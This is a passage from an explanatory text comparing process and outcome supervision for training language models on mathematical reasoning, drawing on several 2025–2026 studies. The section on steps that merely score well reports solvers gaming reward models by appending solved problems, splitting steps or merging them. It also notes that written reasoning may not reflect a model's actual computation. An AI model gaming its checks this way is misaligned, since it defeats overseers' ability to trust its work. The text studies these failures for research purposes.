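| "The average item costs 11/3 dollars, which is 2/3 of a dollar more than a pen." | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "5n + 36 − n = 44" | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

The line about divisibility states a false rule. If Ana had paid 48 dollars, the rule would exclude the correct answer, 6 notebooks. But with 44 dollars it leaves only 0, 4, 8 and 12 notebooks to try, so every rollout soon finds that 4 notebooks and 8 pens cost 44 dollars. The line about averages is true and leads to a neat solution. The average price, 11/3 dollars, is 2/3 of a dollar more than a pen costs, and a notebook costs 2 dollars more than a pen, so a third of the items must be notebooks. A weak model might miss this, round 11/3 to 3.7 and go wrong every time. The last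 line is the solver's original mistake. One rollout corrects it, which is enough for a hard label of 1.

Rollout labels also become less reliable as problems get harder. If a model can finish a problem from a sound step only 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance (0.98⁸) that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets the same label as a false one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

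| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model that judged each step | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best reward model for grade-school problems and by far the worst for olympiad problems, as we would expect if the labels depend on whether the model can finish the solution. The comparison between rollouts and the judging model is the fairest, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels, from Lightman and colleagues' data, cover only MATH problems but gave the best results on the two harder sets.

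When Zhang and colleagues instead used the reward models to choose among eight solutions and counted right answers, the model trained on rollout labels did slightly better than the others, and the one trained on human labels did worst. All three scored within a point of each other, and none beat majority voting. This test doesn't measure whether a reward model rejects right answers reached by bad reasoning. A reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data found the error in only 3.8% of such cases, averaged over the four sets of problems, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

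Four publicly available process reward models gave their lowest score in a solution to the last step more than 40% of the time. Since that step usually contains the answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had shifted from judging the process towards judging the outcome.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows how closely rollout labels are related to outcome supervision. A step's *advantage* is how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. A step that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.4. The advantages of all the steps in a solution add up to the final result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the chance at the start. So rewarding a solver for advantages favours the same best solver as rewarding it for right answers.

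Rewarding each step with its soft label, the chance of reaching the known answer from there, can produce a worse solver. For example, a solver that has reached a 0.9 chance could write ten lines that make no progress and collect 0.9 for each. Their advantages would be zero, because they don't change the chance. Rollouts can help a solver learn which steps led to success, but success still means reaching the known answer.

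### Labels from model critics

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labelled reasoning steps without known answers. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote determined each step's label. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model on the results.

The reward model trained on labels chosen by a vote among several checks scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when each solution had only one check. When the checking model also saw the reference answer, the resulting reward model scored 66.4. The difference of 1.1 points is small, but it suggests that labels from step checking can be at least as good without the reference answer as with it. Rahman and colleagues explain that, with the answer available, the checker tended to approve faulty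 steps that led to a right answer and reject sound steps that led to a wrong one. The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. The vote's labels matched theirs on 89% of steps, and those from a single check matched on 76%.

Training a solver with a version of the reward model that explains its judgments raised the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% after training on known answers. The reward model checked the steps of each solution to reach a yes-or-no verdict, but the solver received only the verdict.

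Re-solving failed as a substitute for known answers. When the researchers rewarded the solver for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, it improved for a while and then collapsed. It had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

*ScalePRM* doesn't show that a weak verifier can supervise a stronger solver, because it didn't test a checker weaker than the model that wrote the solutions. One checker, Qwen3-32B, was larger than that model. When the model checked its own solutions, the score was 65.1, so the method doesn't need a stronger checker. Voting can't remove errors that a checker makes every time, and a checker without an answer key may still solve the problem itself instead of examining the steps.

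### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Many proofs have no short answer to compare, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on whole proofs that experts had graded. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It had to list any faults and then predict the experts' score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

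Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets the full reward even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to do the same by checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on an invented fault earned nothing. The average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. Since the meta-verifier gave these grades, part of the rise could reflect criticisms that it graded too highly.

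As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The researchers automated the labelling as follows:

1. The verifier analyses a proof many times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a real fault, the proof gets 1.
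5. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with those of experts in spot checks. It relies on confirming a reported fault being easier than finding one. But if every analysis misses a fault, the proof gets a perfect score and the next verifier learns to accept that fault.

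The final model wrote and checked its own proofs. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and it could usually identify what was wrong with its other proofs.

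The solver received one score for each proof, so this is not strictly process supervision. But the score depended on whether the reasoning was sound and required no known answer. Supervision can therefore work on problems without known answers, and without a separate label for every step, as long as the verifier checks the steps.

Step labels can also come from formal proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in Lean to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical language. A proof checker's labels don't depend on how well people or language models can judge a step, but they require an accurate translation into Lean and are available only for steps that somebody can formalise.

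### The case for supervising answers

The strongest practical evidence for outcome supervision is how well it has worked. Shao and colleagues report that, in one year, reinforcement learning on final answers took language models from poor results to near-perfect ones on competitions such as AIME. This training needs no step labels, and a program can mark any number of attempts. But the same researchers found that models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

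There is also a theoretical case. It might seem that learning from final results should need far more examples, since a single score has to reveal which of many steps were good. Jia and colleagues prove that it need not. They consider a developer who has only total scores for N solutions and uses them to estimate a reward for each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a solver's predicted average score is at most a constant times

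H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data covers the steps the solver takes. For a given accuracy, the number of solutions required grows with H³ and C. It doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the solution unless C does.

For example, suppose the data comes from a solver that chooses between two moves at random at each of 20 steps, and a new solver always makes the same move. The new solver's complete sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common in its own work as in the data. But each single move is only twice as common, so C is 2 if earlier moves don't affect the situation at later steps. Older analyses of learning from totals depended on the ratio for complete sequences, while this one depends on C.

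For a language model, the situation at each step normally includes all the text so far, so C can be nearly as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Process supervision has the same difficulty, so the comparison between the two still holds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will need little data.

The theorem also assumes that the total score is correct. Comparing answers with a reliable key gives a correct total if the developer wants only right answers. It doesn't if the developer wants sound reasoning, because Ana's solver would get full marks for two errors that cancel. On a problem without a known answer, there may be no correct total. The result is therefore a good reason not to pay for step labels when a trustworthy overall score exists, but not otherwise. Based on their experiments, Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete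 measure of success is available, and process feedback elsewhere.

### Steps that merely score well

Process supervision removes the incentive to corrupt outcomes, but a solver can still learn to exploit the step scorer. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of sound solutions and 5% of faulty ones. If 100 of a solver's 1,000 attempts are sound, the scorer accepts 90 sound and 45 faulty solutions, so a third of the solutions that training reinforces are faulty. On harder problems, where only 10 of 1,000 attempts are sound, the scorer accepts 9 sound and about 50 faulty solutions, so most of the reinforced solutions are faulty even though the scorer's error rates haven't changed.

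Rahman and colleagues saw solvers exploit their reward model in three ways:

- **Adding a solved problem.** Some solvers appended an unrelated problem with a correct solution. The reward model judged that instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.
- **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, solvers divided simple operations into many lines. A solution with four sound steps and one faulty one earns 0.32 from this part of the reward. Splitting the sound steps into 19 raises that to 0.38 without fixing anything.
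- **Merging steps.** Under a rule that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, solvers put the whole solution into one step to avoid the division.

Strict format rules stopped solvers from adding solved problems, and penalties or a different reward formula addressed the other two tricks. All three were easy to notice because they changed the shape of the solution. A plausible but invalid inference would be much harder to detect, and the sneaky provers in prover-verifier games learned to produce convincing wrong solutions. With obfuscated arguments, a solver could also earn high scores for steps whose error nobody can locate.

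Written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and that its written reasoning need not represent it, especially if the model might deceive people. A step checker can establish that a written proof is valid regardless of what the model computed. But when a model recommends buying a company or changing a law, its written reasons may be valid without being the ones that led to the recommendation.

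### Combining answers and step scores

Some newer methods use known answers where they help and step scores where they don't. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses a weakness in a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a solver makes several attempts at a problem and learns from how each compares with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, they score the same and the solver learns nothing from them. A solver that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will fail all eight in a group 66% of the time. On one difficult training set, a solver with 7 billion parameters failed every attempt on 79% of the problems, and training on answers for a full pass through the data lowered that only to 78%.

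*VeriGate* uses only the answers when some attempts succeed and others fail. When all of them fail, it uses a process reward model. *VeriGate* then credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end, and compares this sum with the average over the group. This way, the solver can learn from the better parts of failed attempts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 12% for this solver and 20% for a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters.

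Agrawal and colleagues restrict the step scores in this way because they don't fully trust them. On harder problems, the process reward model gave low scores to many correct solutions. The method therefore relies on step scores for the kind of problem on which they are least reliable, though the scores can't override an answer that is known to be right.

Comparing each score with the group's average also prevents one kind of gaming. If a solver finds a style that raises the credit for every step in every attempt by the same amount, the comparison cancels the gain. The researchers' proof doesn't cover a solver that splits one attempt into more lines, since that would raise the sums only for that attempt.

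*VeriGate* still needs a reference answer for every training problem to check whether all the attempts failed. It can help a solver learn from problems that are currently too hard for the solver, but only if a person or program can already supply the correct answers.

### Tasks without a trustworthy answer

Process supervision matters most where nobody can supply such an answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists open-ended questions, creative writing and complex work by AI agents as areas where programs can't mark the results. Ought's examples were long-range forecasts, policy and research. The table shows why outcomes fail as labels in five such tasks and what a step checker might do instead.

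| Task | Problem with using the outcome | What a step checker could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving an open conjecture | There is no answer to compare apart from the proof | Every inference, if the proof is detailed enough |
| Forecasting a vaccine's effects over 30 years | It comes too late to train on | The data and calculations, but not every estimate |
| Advising on AI policy | Nobody can observe what other policies would have done | Whether the advice follows from its premises |
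| Doing a long task for a user | A satisfied user may have been misled | Each action whose effects are clear in advance |
| Writing a story | Many different results are good, and readers disagree | Very little, since the lines don't follow from one another |

Step checking is best suited to proofs, but researchers have mostly tested process supervision on mathematics problems with short answers that a program can mark. In forecasting and policy, important steps are often estimates that depend on experience, and two experts may label the same step differently. Breaking the task into smaller parts helps only if someone can judge the parts. When laypeople can't check an estimate and experts dispute it, labels from process supervision are no more trustworthy than labels from outcome supervision.
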